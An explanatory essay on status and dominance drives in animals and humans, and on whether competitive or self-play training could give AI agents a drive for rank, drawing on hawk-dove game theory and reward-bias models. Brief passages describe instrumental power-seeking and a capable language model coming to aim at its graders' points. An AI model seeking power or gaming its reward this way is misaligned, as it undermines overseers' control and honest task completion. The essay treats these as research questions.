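# Status and dominance drives: competition in social groups and competitive training of AI agents

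## Status, dominance and what counts as a drive

Many animals that live in groups sort themselves into ranks. In 1922 the zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe reported that in any pair of chickens, one pecks and the other submits. The phrase "pecking order" comes from that work. Humans also rank one another. They compete for titles, form alliances and defer to some colleagues more than to others. In evolutionary accounts, these habits arose from competition within groups over many generations.

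Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also use competition, training programs against one another or against copies of themselves. Could this training give an AI system something like the human appetite for rank, or does it only make the system good at those contests? The answer depends partly on what counts as an appetite for rank, and everyday words such as "dominant" and "ambitious" are used for several different things.

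### Two kinds of rank

Status is an individual's rank in a group, shown by the deference, influence or priority of access that others give them. In *The evolution of prestige*, Henrich and Gil-White (2001) distinguish dominance, which a person holds through force, threat or the power to make others worse off, from prestige, which others grant freely because of the person's skill, knowledge or usefulness to them.

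Their theory explains prestige through copying. People who imitate the most successful members of a group learn better techniques than people who imitate at random. Good imitation requires spending time close to the person being copied, so learners offer flattery and deference in exchange for access. Once many learners do this, newcomers can decide whom to copy by seeing who receives the most deference.

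Dominant individuals, unlike prestigious ones, extract deference by using their power to harm or benefit others, according to *Dominance in humans* (Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, 2022). This doesn't require violence. A supervisor who decides who gets the good shifts can be dominant without ever raising her voice. People fear and avoid dominant individuals rather than admiring and approaching them as they do prestigious ones.

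Dominance is also a relation between individuals rather than a trait of one. A child may dominate a younger brother but be the smallest in class. Size and strength help, but the other side's options matter as much. One part of this is what Zeng and colleagues call "leverage". Subordinates can threaten to withhold something that nobody can force out of them, such as help in a hunt, and some can leave the group. The more leverage subordinates have, the less a dominant individual can take.

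The same person can hold both kinds of rank. A young cook calls his restaurant's head chef on her day off to ask how to rescue a sauce, because she knows more than anyone else in the kitchen. He also works a double shift he hates, because she writes the rota and can dismiss him. If the owner fired her, the cook would stop working the double shifts but might well keep calling her for advice.

Institutions routinely produce this mixture, since they promote people for competence and then give them control over rewards and punishments. The two kinds of rank are still easy to distinguish when measured. In three studies of human groups that Zeng and colleagues cite, the correlation between a person's dominance and prestige lay between −0.12 and 0.17, so one barely predicted the other. A fourth study found a negative correlation.

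Some psychologists reserve the word "status" for prestige. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, define it as respect, admiration and voluntary deference, and they exclude studies of dominance from their review. They remark that few scholars, if any, have proposed a basic human need to gain influence through fear. The distinction matters when reasoning from people to AI systems, because evidence that humans want respect is not evidence that they want to coerce others, and coercion would be more worrying in an AI system.

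### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Suppose that in every project meeting Ana decides and Ben gives way. An observer who sees only the meetings cannot tell why.

Ana may have learned a role, which is a pattern of behaviour towards particular partners, such as always yielding to one and never to another. She pushed a few times, Ben backed down, and both found that this got them through the agenda quickly. Ana may give way to a different colleague.

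Ana may instead want power as a means. She cares about shipping the product by June and thinks the date will slip unless she makes the decisions. If somebody else could guarantee the date, she would gladly skip the meetings. Writers on AI use the term "instrumental convergence" for the argument that almost any goal gives an agent this kind of reason to seek power. The argument doesn't assume that the agent values rank for its own sake.

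The remaining possibility is a drive, which is a motive to have something for its own sake. A drive persists even when having the thing brings no further gain. In that case, Ana likes being the one who decides, and the June date is incidental.

Three tests help to separate these explanations: whether the behaviour continues when rank brings no reward (persistence), whether the agent will give up some other reward to get or keep its rank (sacrifice), and whether it still strives for rank with new partners and on new tasks (carry-over).

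| | Rank pays nothing, now or later | Rank costs other rewards | New partners and new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Fades as the agent relearns | Fades as the agent relearns | Mostly absent |
| Power as a means | Stops once the agent notices | Continues only if later gains cover the cost | Appears wherever power would help |
| Drive | Continues | Continues, up to some price | Appears |

None of the tests is enough alone. The carry-over test is good at showing that an agent is only playing a role, but poor at distinguishing a drive from the pursuit of power as a means, since power is useful in many tasks. To make that distinction, the experimenter has to remove every later use of rank. Huberman, Loch and Önçüler tried to do this in *Status as a Valued Resource* by having strangers compete for a round of applause and then part ways.

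In psychology, Anderson and colleagues drew four criteria for a "fundamental" human motive from earlier theories. The motive must affect long-term well-being and health, steer many kinds of behaviour across many settings, be an end in itself rather than a by-product of another motive, and appear in people of every culture, age, gender and personality.

The middle two correspond closely to the tests above. The other two suit a species better than a machine, because there is no agreed measure of an AI system's well-being and one trained system could have a drive that another lacks.

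Their way of testing whether a motive is a by-product of another is worth borrowing, though. To show that it isn't, a researcher has to identify the other motive and control for it. The rival theory in their field holds that people seek status only to be liked and accepted, so they looked for studies that measured acceptance separately and checked whether status still predicted happiness when acceptance was held constant.

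### A title without pay

A manager fights for months to become a vice-president, although the title carries no extra salary. Does she have a drive for rank?

An employee who fights for a title with no raise does not necessarily pass the persistence test, because the title may bring other benefits. It may get her calls returned, protect her from the next round of redundancies or impress a future employer. Fighting just as hard in her last year before retirement would be stronger evidence of a drive for status, since job security and future employers would matter less by then.

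For the sacrifice test, her employer could offer her a choice between the title and a $5,000 rise. If she chose the title, that would be some evidence of a drive for status, and her employer could estimate roughly how much the title is worth to her by increasing the offer until she took the money.

Carry-over concerns her behavior outside the office. If she also campaigns to chair her tennis club and her residents' association, among people who have never met her colleagues, she is more likely to have a drive. If she competes only with one particular rival at work, she has something closer to a role. If she stops competing once she is given authority over her own budget, she wanted power as a means to an end.

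Larkin studied a real case close to this one in *Paying $30,000 for a Gold Star*. Each year, a large software company admitted the top tenth of its salespeople to a "Sales Club". Members got a gold star on their business cards, a company-wide email from the chief executive and a short resort trip worth at most $2,000.

Commission rates at the company rose with a seller's total sales for the quarter. A $250,000 sale might earn 2% in a quarter with no other sales and 24% in a quarter with more than $6 million in other sales. A seller who expected a huge deal in January would therefore earn more commission by holding smaller deals until then, but those deals would count towards that year's club only if they closed by the end of the year.

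Larkin estimated from such choices that the average seller valued membership at about $27,000 in commission. Membership brought no visible gain in later sales, pay or promotion.

That seems to meet the tests of persistence and sacrifice. Yet Larkin attributes it to a taste for competition rather than a desire for status, because men and longer-serving staff paid more for the award than women and newcomers did. The inference is weak, since women made up less than a tenth of the sales force and people who already have some standing may want more of it. Still, wanting to win and wanting to rank above others are different motives, and the same prize can satisfy both. The two are also easy to confuse in a program trained by winning games.

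### Rewards, policies and self-play

In AI research, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose them. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network, whose weights are adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an observation into an action.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and score. After each action the training program records a number, the reward. What counts in the end is the return, the sum of rewards over time with later ones discounted:

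G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the successive rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. In one common method, the training program compares the return after an action with the average return from the same situation. It then adjusts the weights to make actions with above-average returns more likely. Over many repetitions, the average return rises.

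In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents are trained by reward in a shared environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. For example, two delivery robots might meet at a narrow corridor, where each can enter or wait. If one enters while the other waits, the first gets through quickly and scores 10, and the other goes second and scores 8. If both enter, they crash and score −5 each. If both wait, both score 0.

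A robot's best choice depends on how often its partner enters. If the partner enters with probability p, entering earns the robot 10(1 − p) − 5p = 10 − 15p on average, and waiting earns it 8p. The two are equal when p is 10/23, or about 43%. Waiting is better if the partner enters more often than that, and entering is better if it enters less often.

If the two robots now train together, each with its own policy, robot A might by chance enter slightly more than 43% of the time. Robot B then gets more reward by waiting, so training makes B wait more, which further increases A's reward for entering. Before long, A always enters and B always waits.

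An observer would call A dominant, but this process doesn't require A to represent rank, and its policy may just be "enter corridors".

Self-play trains an agent against current or earlier copies of itself, a method best known from programs that play chess and Go. Under self-play, a single network would control both robots. If both see the same thing, the network has no way to send one in and hold the other back, and training pushes it towards entering about 43% of the time. Each robot then earns roughly 3.5 points a round, with many crashes.

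If each robot can see which end of the corridor it stands at, the network can learn to send in the robot on the left while the one on the right waits, which earns 9 points on average. This resembles a traffic rule more than a hierarchy. The same weights produce both going first and giving way.

### Why the reward need not be the goal

Training a robot on points does not by itself make it want points. The reward is a number that the training program uses to change the weights of the robot's policy, and the robot's sensors don't have to register it. After training, the developers can stop computing the reward, and the policy will run as before.

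Training favours any policy that scores well in the situations that come up, and policies with different aims can score the same. Suppose a charging dock always stands at the far end of a corridor, under a green lamp, and the robot that arrives first always scores more. A robot might learn to head for the dock, to head for green lamps or to get ahead of other robots. All three would earn the same return, so which one it learns depends on other things, such as what the network picks up most easily and what it has already learned.

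A program's aims can differ from its training objective. A program trained only to win may not develop anything that amounts to caring about winning. Training on a harmless task may also give a program an aim that nobody directly rewarded. If a system can work out how its graders award points, as a capable language model may be able to, it could come to aim at the points themselves.

The gap also complicates the tests for a drive. Developers often freeze an agent's weights when training ends, and the agent then repeats its habits however many points it loses, because it can no longer learn. If robot A is paired after training with a new partner that also always enters, A will collide with it every time and lose 5 points, when waiting would have earned 8. This can look like persistence, sacrifice and even carry-over to a new partner when A is only repeating a habit it can't unlearn.

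For that reason, the carry-over test has to include new tasks as well as new partners. A could be placed in an open hall where each robot has its own dock and arriving first earns nothing. If A drives straight to its dock, it had learned a habit specific to corridors. If it detours to block the other robot and reaches its own dock late, a drive for rank becomes a serious possibility.

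## Why the payoff of aggression depends on what others do

The best move for a corridor robot depended on how often its partner entered. Animals that compete for food, territory or mates face a similar problem. Selection is frequency-dependent when a trait's success depends on how common it and rival traits are in the population.

Under positive frequency dependence, a trait benefits its carriers more as it becomes more common. A bird that has tasted a few foul-tasting red beetles avoids other red beetles, so a red beetle is safest where red beetles are common, and whichever colour starts out common tends to take over.

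Under negative frequency dependence, a trait benefits its bearers less as it spreads, which can keep several types in a population indefinitely. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* (Falk, Webster and Rubenstein, 2026) describes a marine crustacean whose females gather inside sponges. Some males fight to monopolise a group of females. Others look like females, or are very small, and slip past the guards to mate. Sneaking works best when few males do it. Over a lifetime, the three kinds of male do equally well.

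### Hawks and doves

Aggression is a likely case of negative frequency dependence, because a threat works only on an opponent that backs down.

Biologists came to this idea by asking why fighting animals hold back. In many snake species, rival males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but don't attack when an opponent turns and exposes its side. The accepted explanation was that restraint protects the species from needless injuries. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, doubted this because selection for the good of a group is effective only in rather special circumstances. They asked whether restraint could benefit the individual animal.

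"The Logic of Animal Conflict" reports 2,000 simulated contests for each pairing of five strategies. "Hawk" always fought dangerously until it was injured or its opponent fled. "Mouse" never fought dangerously and fled as soon as its opponent fought dangerously. In a population of Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5 points per contest and a Mouse averaged +19.5, so Mice could spread.

The "Retaliator" strategy, which fought by the conventions unless its opponent broke them, did better. Once Retaliators were common, no other strategy could beat them, although Mouse could do equally well. Maynard Smith and Price called such a strategy evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare alternative can displace it once it is common.

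The standard hawk–dove game has only two strategies. Hawks escalate until they win or get hurt, and doves display but retreat if the opponent escalates. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, give its payoffs in terms of the value of the resource, V, and the cost of injury, here called C. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning V or losing C. Two doves each have an even chance of winning V without a fight. With V = 2 and C = 4, an animal's average payoff is:

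| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −1 | V = 2 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 1 |

The payoffs are changes in expected offspring, so −1 means one fewer than the animal would have had without the contest.

Suppose a share p of the population are hawks and animals meet at random. A hawk then earns −1 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − 3p on average, and a dove earns 1 − p. The two are equal when p = 1/2. More generally, they are equal when p = V/C, provided the loss from injury, C, exceeds the value of the resource, V.

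At that point everyone averages 0.5. If all the animals were doves, everyone would average 1, but that population would be unstable because a single hawk among doves earns 2. A population of only hawks is also unstable, because each hawk earns −1 and a lone dove earns 0.

In the stable mix, either half the animals are lifelong hawks or every animal escalates half the time, as if flipping a coin. The coin-flipping strategy is stable if a few pure hawks or doves arriving in the population would do worse than the coin-flippers. Every strategy averages 0.5 against a coin-flipper, so hawks could spread only by doing better than coin-flippers in the rare meetings with other hawks. They do worse, averaging −1 while a coin-flipper averages −0.5. Pure doves also fail to spread, because they average 1 against another dove while a coin-flipper averages 1.5.

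If the value of the resource (V) exceeds the loss from injury (C), restraint disappears. With V = 5 and C = 4, a hawk averages 0.5 even against another hawk, while a dove earns nothing against a hawk. Everyone ends up playing hawk and averaging 0.5, although a population of doves would average 2.5.

More dangerous weapons don't always make animals more cautious. In the 1973 simulation, each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. Maynard Smith and Price note that a 90% chance would have made Hawk stable, because the animal that struck first would usually end the contest before its opponent could retaliate.

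### How the mix settles

The replicator equation describes how the share of each strategy changes over time. Taylor and Jonker proposed it in 1978 and Zeeman in 1979, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*. For hawks it is:

dp/dt = p(f_H − f̄)

Here dp/dt is the rate at which the hawks' share p changes, f_H is a hawk's average payoff and f̄ is the population's average payoff. The hawks' share grows when they do better than average and shrinks when they do worse. In the example, the equation becomes dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is positive when p is below one half and negative when p is above it.

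When only 10% of animals are hawks, a hawk nearly always meets a dove and takes the whole resource. Its average payoff is 1.7, against 0.9 for a dove, so hawks spread. When 90% are hawks, a hawk mostly fights other hawks and averages −0.7. A dove rarely wins anything but doesn't get hurt, and it averages 0.1, so hawks decline.

The average payoff across the population is 1 − 2p², so it falls as the proportion of hawks, p, rises from zero to one half. Hawks still spread in this model because a strategy's growth depends only on whether it currently does better than the others.

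The equation assumes a very large population that mixes at random, and it introduces no new strategies. It also assumes that every opponent is a stranger and gives no sign of whether it will fight.

### From fights to settled rank

Fights become less common when animals can see a difference between them. Suppose that in every contest one animal reaches the resource before the other, and that each animal is first in half of its contests. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that the rule "escalate if you were first, retreat if you were second" is stable, even if being first gives no advantage in a fight.

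With V = 2 and C = 4, animals that follow the rule never fight each other. Each wins 2 in half its contests and nothing in the rest, for an average of 1. A hawk among them wins 2 when it is first but fights when it is second, so it averages 0.5. A dove also averages 0.5, because it shares when it is first and retreats when it is second. The opposite rule, in which the latecomer escalates and the first arrival retreats, is just as stable, so the rule is a convention, like the one that sent in the robot on the left.

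Most real differences between contestants also affect who would win. When two funnel-web spiders fight over a web, they vibrate it, which reveals which one is heavier, and the lighter one retreats. Maynard Smith (1989) recounts in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* that gluing a small lead weight to a likely loser's back can make it the winner. Serious fights are more likely when the contestants have poor information about the difference between them.

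Arriving first is a temporary advantage, since the animals may swap places the next time they meet. Their identities don't change, so if they meet repeatedly and remember who won, the earlier result can settle every later contest in the same animal's favor. *Formation of Dominance Relationships via Strategy Updating in an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (2013) defines a pair as being in a dominance relation when one animal persistently plays hawk and the other persistently plays dove.

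The subordinate gets nothing from these meetings, but it may have no better option. If it fought back with an even chance of winning, its average payoff would be −1, and a weaker animal would do worse.

The prospect of later meetings also makes the first fight more important. Suppose two strangers will meet 20 times, each time over 2 units of food, and the winner of the first fight will take all the food from then on. The first fight then decides who gets 40 units, so if an injury is equivalent to losing 4 units, both should escalate. An animal can fight hard for rank without valuing rank for itself, because winning also brings it the food at the 19 later meals. Once the fight is settled, each animal has learned a role.

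In *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*, Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2019) ran tournaments among 16 strategies for repeated contests, varying how much losing a fight harmed the loser and how evenly matched the animals were. Sharing was stable only when losing did little harm and the two animals were about equally strong. In most other conditions, dominance relations were stable. When animals could learn each other's strength only by fighting, the best strategies fought for a limited period and then settled into a relationship without fights.

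An animal's past results can also affect its contests with strangers. An animal that has won is more likely to win again (the winner effect), and one that has lost is more likely to lose again (the loser effect). A hen that has just lost to one bird may give way to the next bird she meets, even if she could beat it. Early luck can therefore leave two equally strong hens far apart in rank. Researchers have looked for similar hierarchies among artificial agents.

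A hen that wins twice may then challenge a stranger because her wins were evidence that she is strong, and a strong hen has more to gain from a fight over food. She could do this without having a drive for rank.

### Hurting a rival in a small group

The animals discussed so far harm others only to gain something. Spite, as the biologist W. D. Hamilton used the term, is harming oneself to harm another more. The standard replicator equation rules out spite in a very large population, because the spiteful animal lowers its own fitness, while the damage to one rival barely lowers the population's average.

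In *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, Schaffer (1988) extended the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy to finite populations. He found that a player with such a strategy acts partly to lower its competitors' payoffs, and more so in smaller populations.

A simple case shows why. Suppose one animal in a population of N pays a cost c to take d from one rival. Its own payoff falls by c. The average payoff of the other N − 1 animals falls by d/(N − 1). The spiteful animal comes out ahead of its rivals' average if:

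d/(N − 1) > c

Suppose d = 5, c = 1 and each animal would otherwise have 10 offspring. In a population of five, the spiteful animal has 9, its victim has 5 and the other three have 10 each. The other four average 8.75, so the spiteful animal's trait can spread even though the act reduced its own offspring. In the formula, 5/4 = 1.25, which is more than 1.

In a population of 101, the same act spreads the loss over 100 rivals, so the formula gives 5/100 = 0.05, far below the cost of 1. The rivals average 9.95, and the spiteful animal still has 9. With these values of d and c, spite breaks even in a population of six and leaves the spiteful animal below its rivals' average in any larger one.

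Even in the group of five, the three bystanders do best, because they benefit from the victim's loss and lose nothing themselves. An animal would therefore rather have another animal do the harming.

The relevant population size is the number of animals that compete with one another, which can be small even in a species with millions of members. If five wasps compete only among themselves for places in one nest, the population size is five.

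*Prejudice driven spite* (2025) reports a similar effect of population size in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. Under strong selection, spite was less common in model populations of 100 than in those of 10 or 20.

Spite can also spread in a large population if selection compares each animal only with its opponent. Morgan and Steiglitz proposed an equation for this case in 2003. It replaces an animal's payoff with its payoff minus its opponent's. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) reproduces the equation.

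This change makes the hawk–dove game zero-sum, like chess, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. A hawk finishes 2 ahead of a dove, and two animals of the same type finish level. If a share p are hawks, a hawk's average lead is 2(1 − p) and a dove's is −2p. Hawks therefore do 2 better than doves whatever the value of p, and they take over completely. Every animal then averages −1, compared with 0.5 in the ordinary game. Injuries no longer hold hawks back, because on average a fight hurts the opponent just as much.

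### Competition without a fixed optimum

Darwin's theory of sexual selection covered competition for mates. The biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard argued in 1979 and 1983 that animals also compete socially for food, nesting sites and other resources. *Can Neglected Tropical Diseases Compromise Human Wellbeing* explains that she called the wider process "social selection", which includes sexual selection as the part where animals compete for mates.

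Falk and colleagues give the white-necked jacobin, a hummingbird, as one example. Some females have the plumage of males, which are more aggressive. Other hummingbirds attack these females less, so these females get more nectar. The plumage helps them compete for food, even though it looks like an ornament for attracting mates.

Male and female vertebrates also compete for rank. *Social competition and selection in males and females* lists this as one of four forms of social competition that are common in both sexes, along with competitive displays, fighting and suppressing the reproduction of rivals.

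When rank depends on size, how large an animal must be to rank first depends on the size of its rivals. A stag large enough to rank first today might rank fifth among his rivals' larger descendants, and only one stag can be first however large they all become. Adaptation to a climate is different, because the fur thickness that best suits a fox in a cold place stays the same when other foxes grow thicker fur.

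Maynard Smith and Price analysed a contest that shows how the payoff of aggression depends on what others do. Two animals that can't injure each other display until one gives up, and the one that persists longer gets a prize. Both lose the time they spend displaying.

Suppose the prize is worth 2 and every animal is willing to spend up to 1. Each wins half its contests and spends 1 every time, so it gains nothing on average. A mutant willing to spend 1.1 wins every time. It still spends only 1, because the contest ends when its opponent gives up, so it gains 1. Once its descendants are common, a mutant willing to spend 1.2 can beat them. This continues until the animals are spending more than 2, and then an animal does better by giving up at once.

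The stable pattern is for animals to vary unpredictably in how long they persist, with short efforts more common than long ones; no single level of persistence is stable. In that population, the combined effort of two contestants equals the value of the prize on average. On average, neither gains anything from competing, but an animal that always gave up immediately would do no better.

### When fighting for a higher rank evolves

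*Transmission of social status drives cooperation and offspring philopatry* (Rodrigues and Gardner, 2023) shows with a mathematical model that a society with ranks does not necessarily breed animals that fight their way up. In the model, animals live in small groups with high-status and low-status breeders, and high-status mothers have more offspring. Some offspring stay in the group and compete for its breeding places, and others leave. A mother can have fewer offspring herself to increase or reduce the number that her groupmates have.

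Harm by high-status individuals against lower-status ones evolved fairly easily. When mothers did not pass on their status and high-status mothers had more offspring, selection favoured high-status mothers that harmed others and low-status mothers that helped. A high-status mother has more young competing for local places, so she loses more when her neighbours add to the competition.

When mothers passed their status on to their young, high-status mothers did less harm. Their young already had an advantage, so these mothers had less to gain from removing weaker competitors.

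In Rodrigues and Gardner's model, subordinates evolved harmful behaviour, which they might use to fight for higher status, only under a narrow range of conditions. High status must bring valuable resources, the behaviour must be effective at gaining status, and some individuals must benefit directly from it. Those individuals are mainly the subordinate's own offspring.

Changes that help meet one requirement often work against another. Greater inequality makes a high position more valuable, but it also leaves low-status mothers with fewer offspring who could take that position. Inheritance of status also makes a high position more valuable, because descendants can keep it, but harder for anyone else to win.

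Less inequality can therefore strengthen selection for status-seeking. Suppose a high-status mother has ten offspring and a low-status mother has one. If a low-status mother's aggression gives each of her offspring a 10% chance of rising to high status, her single offspring would have 0.9 extra young on average, because high status would give it ten instead of one. Now suppose low-status mothers have six offspring each. Rising would give each offspring only four extra young, but six offspring have a chance to rise, so the total expected gain is 2.4. This calculation is much cruder than the model, which also includes the drawbacks of aggression and the competition among relatives, but it shows how selection can favor more aggression even when high status brings a smaller benefit.

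Rodrigues and Gardner cite the wasp *Parischnogaster mellyi*, in which some studies suggest that aggression is higher when fertility is more equal. This fits the model, but it is evidence from only one species.

The model also has just two ranks and no alliances, so it can't show how often status-seeking should evolve in a society as complicated as a human one. It describes what animals do rather than what they want. A wasp could attack its nestmates by reflex, without finding higher rank rewarding.

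## How selection can turn a contest strategy into a motive

A wasp that attacks by reflex needs no motive, because selection can set how often it attacks. Many animals instead learn to repeat what turned out well before, so they need an internal signal of what counts as turning out well. They use pleasures and pains, such as the taste of food and the pain of a bite, because they can't use the number of their descendants, most of whom they will never see. They inherit their sensitivity to these pleasures and pains.

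If these feelings matched exactly what each outcome adds to fitness, the animal would learn the action that best serves its fitness, given what its companions are doing. But selection may not favour an exact match. In several models it favours a reward bias, an inherited difference between how rewarding an outcome feels to a learner and what it adds to fitness. An animal with this bias wants an outcome more, or less, than the outcome's effect on fitness would justify.

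### Why companions can exploit an accurate learner

*The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (McNamara, Dall and colleagues, 2024) begins with a game for five players. In each round, every player chooses one of two actions, here called left and right, and earns one point for each player who chose the opposite action. If everyone chooses at random, each player earns 2 points per round on average.

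Now let four players learn from their rewards while the fifth always chooses right. Call p the share of rounds in which a learner chooses right. A learner who goes left earns 1 point from the fixed player and, on average, 3p from the other three learners. A learner who goes right earns nothing from the fixed player and 3(1 − p) from the other learners. Learners drift towards whichever side pays better, so they settle where both sides pay the same:

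1 + 3p = 3(1 − p)

The solution is p = 1/3. The learners go left two-thirds of the time, so the fixed player has 4 × 2/3 = 8/3 of them opposite on average. It earns about 2.67 instead of 2.

Each learner still earns 2 and could not do better by changing sides. But the fixed player earns more than the learners do, which is enough for its trait to spread.

The fixed player's advantage comes entirely from the others' learning. If the other four kept choosing at random, the fixed player would earn 2 whatever it did. A less consistent player, who goes right three-quarters of the time, earns about 2.17 among learners. McNamara and colleagues add that the others learn faster from a companion that behaves in an extreme way.

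Stubbornness stops being an advantage when too many players are stubborn. If three players always go right, the two learners both go left and get 3 each, while the stubborn players get 2 each. If all five always go right, everyone gets nothing. A player can therefore do better by leaning towards one side but continuing to learn, in case the others lean the same way.

The fixed player's advantage also shrinks as the group grows, because each learner's rewards depend less on any one companion. By the same calculation, the fixed player gets 33% more than a learner in a group of five, about 13% more in a group of ten and 2% more in a group of fifty.

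### Two ways to bias a learner

McNamara and colleagues gave their simulated animals one of two common learning rules. Under action-value learning, an animal keeps an estimate of the reward from each action. After acting, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward it has just received:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (reward − old estimate)

If the learning rate a is 0.1, an old estimate of 1 and a reward of 2 give a new estimate of 1.1. The animal mostly chooses the action with the higher estimate and occasionally tries the other.

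Selection can bias this rule by changing the reward. A berry might feel 20% more rewarding to a bird that stole it than to one that found it. The bird's estimate of the value of stealing then settles too high, and experience never corrects it because the bird has no more accurate measure of the berry's worth.

The other rule is actor–critic learning, in which the animal stores how strongly it favours one action and how much reward it expects overall. It favours the action it just took more strongly if the result beats its expectation, and less strongly if the result falls short.

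Selection can bias an actor–critic learner by inclining it toward certain actions from birth. A bird might be born inclined to steal food, even though the reward it feels from eating each berry accurately reflects the berry's value. Experience could remove this inclination, but often won't, because a bird that steals early pushes its companions into searching for food, which leaves more to steal.

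In simulations by McNamara and colleagues, an inflated reward for winning, which is a motive, had similar effects to an inborn tendency to attack, which is closer to a habit. Selection acts only on the effects, so a species that evolved to be stubborn in contests may have evolved a desire to win, a habit of attacking or an exaggerated sense of its own strength.

Selection can also change an animal's fighting ability without changing its motives. *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games* (Király, Varga and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in which fighting ability evolves, changing an animal's chance of winning a fight and how much losing one harms it.

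### Overvaluing the selfish action

The hawk–dove game gives a reason to expect a bias towards aggression, at least in small groups, whereas the five-player game does not, because it is symmetrical. For example, ten animals might compete for a resource worth 2, with an injury worth −4. Five always play hawk and five always play dove. Each hawk averages 0.67 per contest across its possible opponents, four hawks and five doves, while each dove averages 0.44 across five hawks and four doves.

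No animal gains by switching strategy. A dove that became a sixth hawk would average only 0.33, and a hawk that became a dove would average 0.56, which is less than it gets now. The hawks are still better off than the doves, so each animal would do best by getting its companions to be the doves.

McNamara, Houston and Leimar (2021), in *Learning, exploitation and bias in games*, prove that this holds for games with negative frequency dependence in which one action benefits the rest of the group. When no animal can gain by switching actions, those that take the more selfish action earn more.

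They then simulated populations of 15,000 learners divided into small groups. Each animal inherited a number α that multiplied how rewarding the resource felt, but it felt the harm of losing a fight accurately. An animal with α = 1 also felt the resource's true value, while one with α = 1.5 experienced a resource worth 2 as if it were worth 3.

An animal with α above 1 earned more than its accurate companions. It played hawk more often, so its companions did worse when they played hawk and learned to play it less. When α could evolve, it soon rose above 1 in small groups. It rose less in larger groups and stayed close to 1 in groups of 50.

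After α had evolved, most of these animals would at first have earned slightly more per contest by playing dove. But if one had played dove more often, its companions would have learned to play hawk more often, and it would have lost what it gained.

A human negotiator might reach the same policy by thinking ahead. The simulated animals can't plan or recognise one another, but an inflated reward is enough to make them hold out.

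The population's average fitness fell as the bias evolved. The same thing happened in a game about sharing a common food source and in the producer–scrounger game, where an animal can search for food or take a share of what others find.

The one exception was the producer–scrounger game with groups of three or four, where no stable division into searchers and scroungers exists. There the bias was reversed, and animals undervalued scrounged food.

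The earlier paper *Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias* models individuals who learn how much effort to put into a joint project, such as two parents feeding their young. Selection can make that effort feel like more of a burden than it is, so everyone puts in less.

None of these animals values rank. In the hawk–dove simulations, they overvalue food relative to injury, so without food they would have no reason to fight. The scroungers are a little closer to enjoying the contest, because the same food is more rewarding to them when another animal found it.

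In their 2024 paper, McNamara and colleagues asked whether all animals should evolve the same bias. In the producer–scrounger game with groups of ten, selection moved the average bias to a point where food felt about 11% more rewarding if scrounged than if found. But once the population reached that point, animals with a stronger or weaker bias did better than those with the average bias, a pattern biologists call disruptive selection.

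In simulations with asexual reproduction, the population split into three types after 50,000 generations. Some animals overvalued scrounged food, some overvalued food they found themselves, and the rest were nearly unbiased and adapted to whichever companions they had.

In the hawk–dove game, this splitting pressure was very weak, so the model gives little reason to expect reward bias alone to divide a species into born hawks and born doves.

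The pressure became much stronger when fighting ability could also vary. Poor fighters in this version had an advantage outside the contests, and those with an inborn reluctance to play hawk did especially well. When only ability evolved, a distinct group of very poor fighters still emerged and soon learned not to play hawk.

### Inheriting a taste for aggression and learning a rank

The players in the games described so far have no ranks. Olof Leimar added ranks in a 2021 model, which he then extended with Redouan Bshary. In *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, Leimar and Bshary (2022) simulated 2,000 groups of eight animals over thousands of generations. The animals differ in fighting ability and meet in pairs. In each round of a contest, an animal is either aggressive or submissive.

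An animal feels a reward when it is aggressive, and also a penalty if its opponent is aggressive too. The stronger the opponent, the larger the penalty. An animal therefore learns to be aggressive towards opponents that give way and submissive towards opponents that hurt it. By the end of the season the group has a hierarchy. Fighting also does real damage, which weakens an animal and can kill it. The survivors then reproduce, and their rank determines how some or all of the group's offspring are divided among them.

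Each animal learns its own rank, but it inherits nine traits that control how it learns. These include how fast it learns, how inclined it is to attack at first, how much it learns from watching others, how rewarding it finds aggression, and how far it generalises from a fight with one opponent to its behaviour towards the rest.

Aggression feels rewarding to the animals in the model because, in earlier generations, it led to rank and rank led to offspring. An attack brings no immediate food or offspring. If the experimenters removed the reproductive benefit of rank, the animals would still enjoy aggression until many generations of selection had changed the trait.

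The animals value aggression for itself, which amounts to a drive, but not a drive for rank, because they cannot perceive rank. Leimar and Bshary also built the capacity to enjoy aggression into their animals, and selection only adjusted its strength.

#### When more depends on rank

Reproductive skew is how unequally a group's members share its reproduction. Leimar and Bshary varied the proportion of offspring that depended on rank and the share of those offspring that went to the top ranks. Increasing either led to more fighting and more damage, but most pairs still settled their relationship in their first contest.

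Low-ranking animals did not always fight hard. Suppose a group of eight animals has 16 offspring, with 20% going to the top animal because of its rank and the rest shared equally among all eight. The top animal then averages 4.8 offspring and each of the others 1.6. A weak animal has little chance of reaching the top, and it can have 1.6 offspring without trying, provided it survives. Under these conditions, weak animals evolved to give up early. When all 16 offspring went to the top animal, the others had no offspring to lose by fighting, and the bottom-ranked animals fought considerably more.

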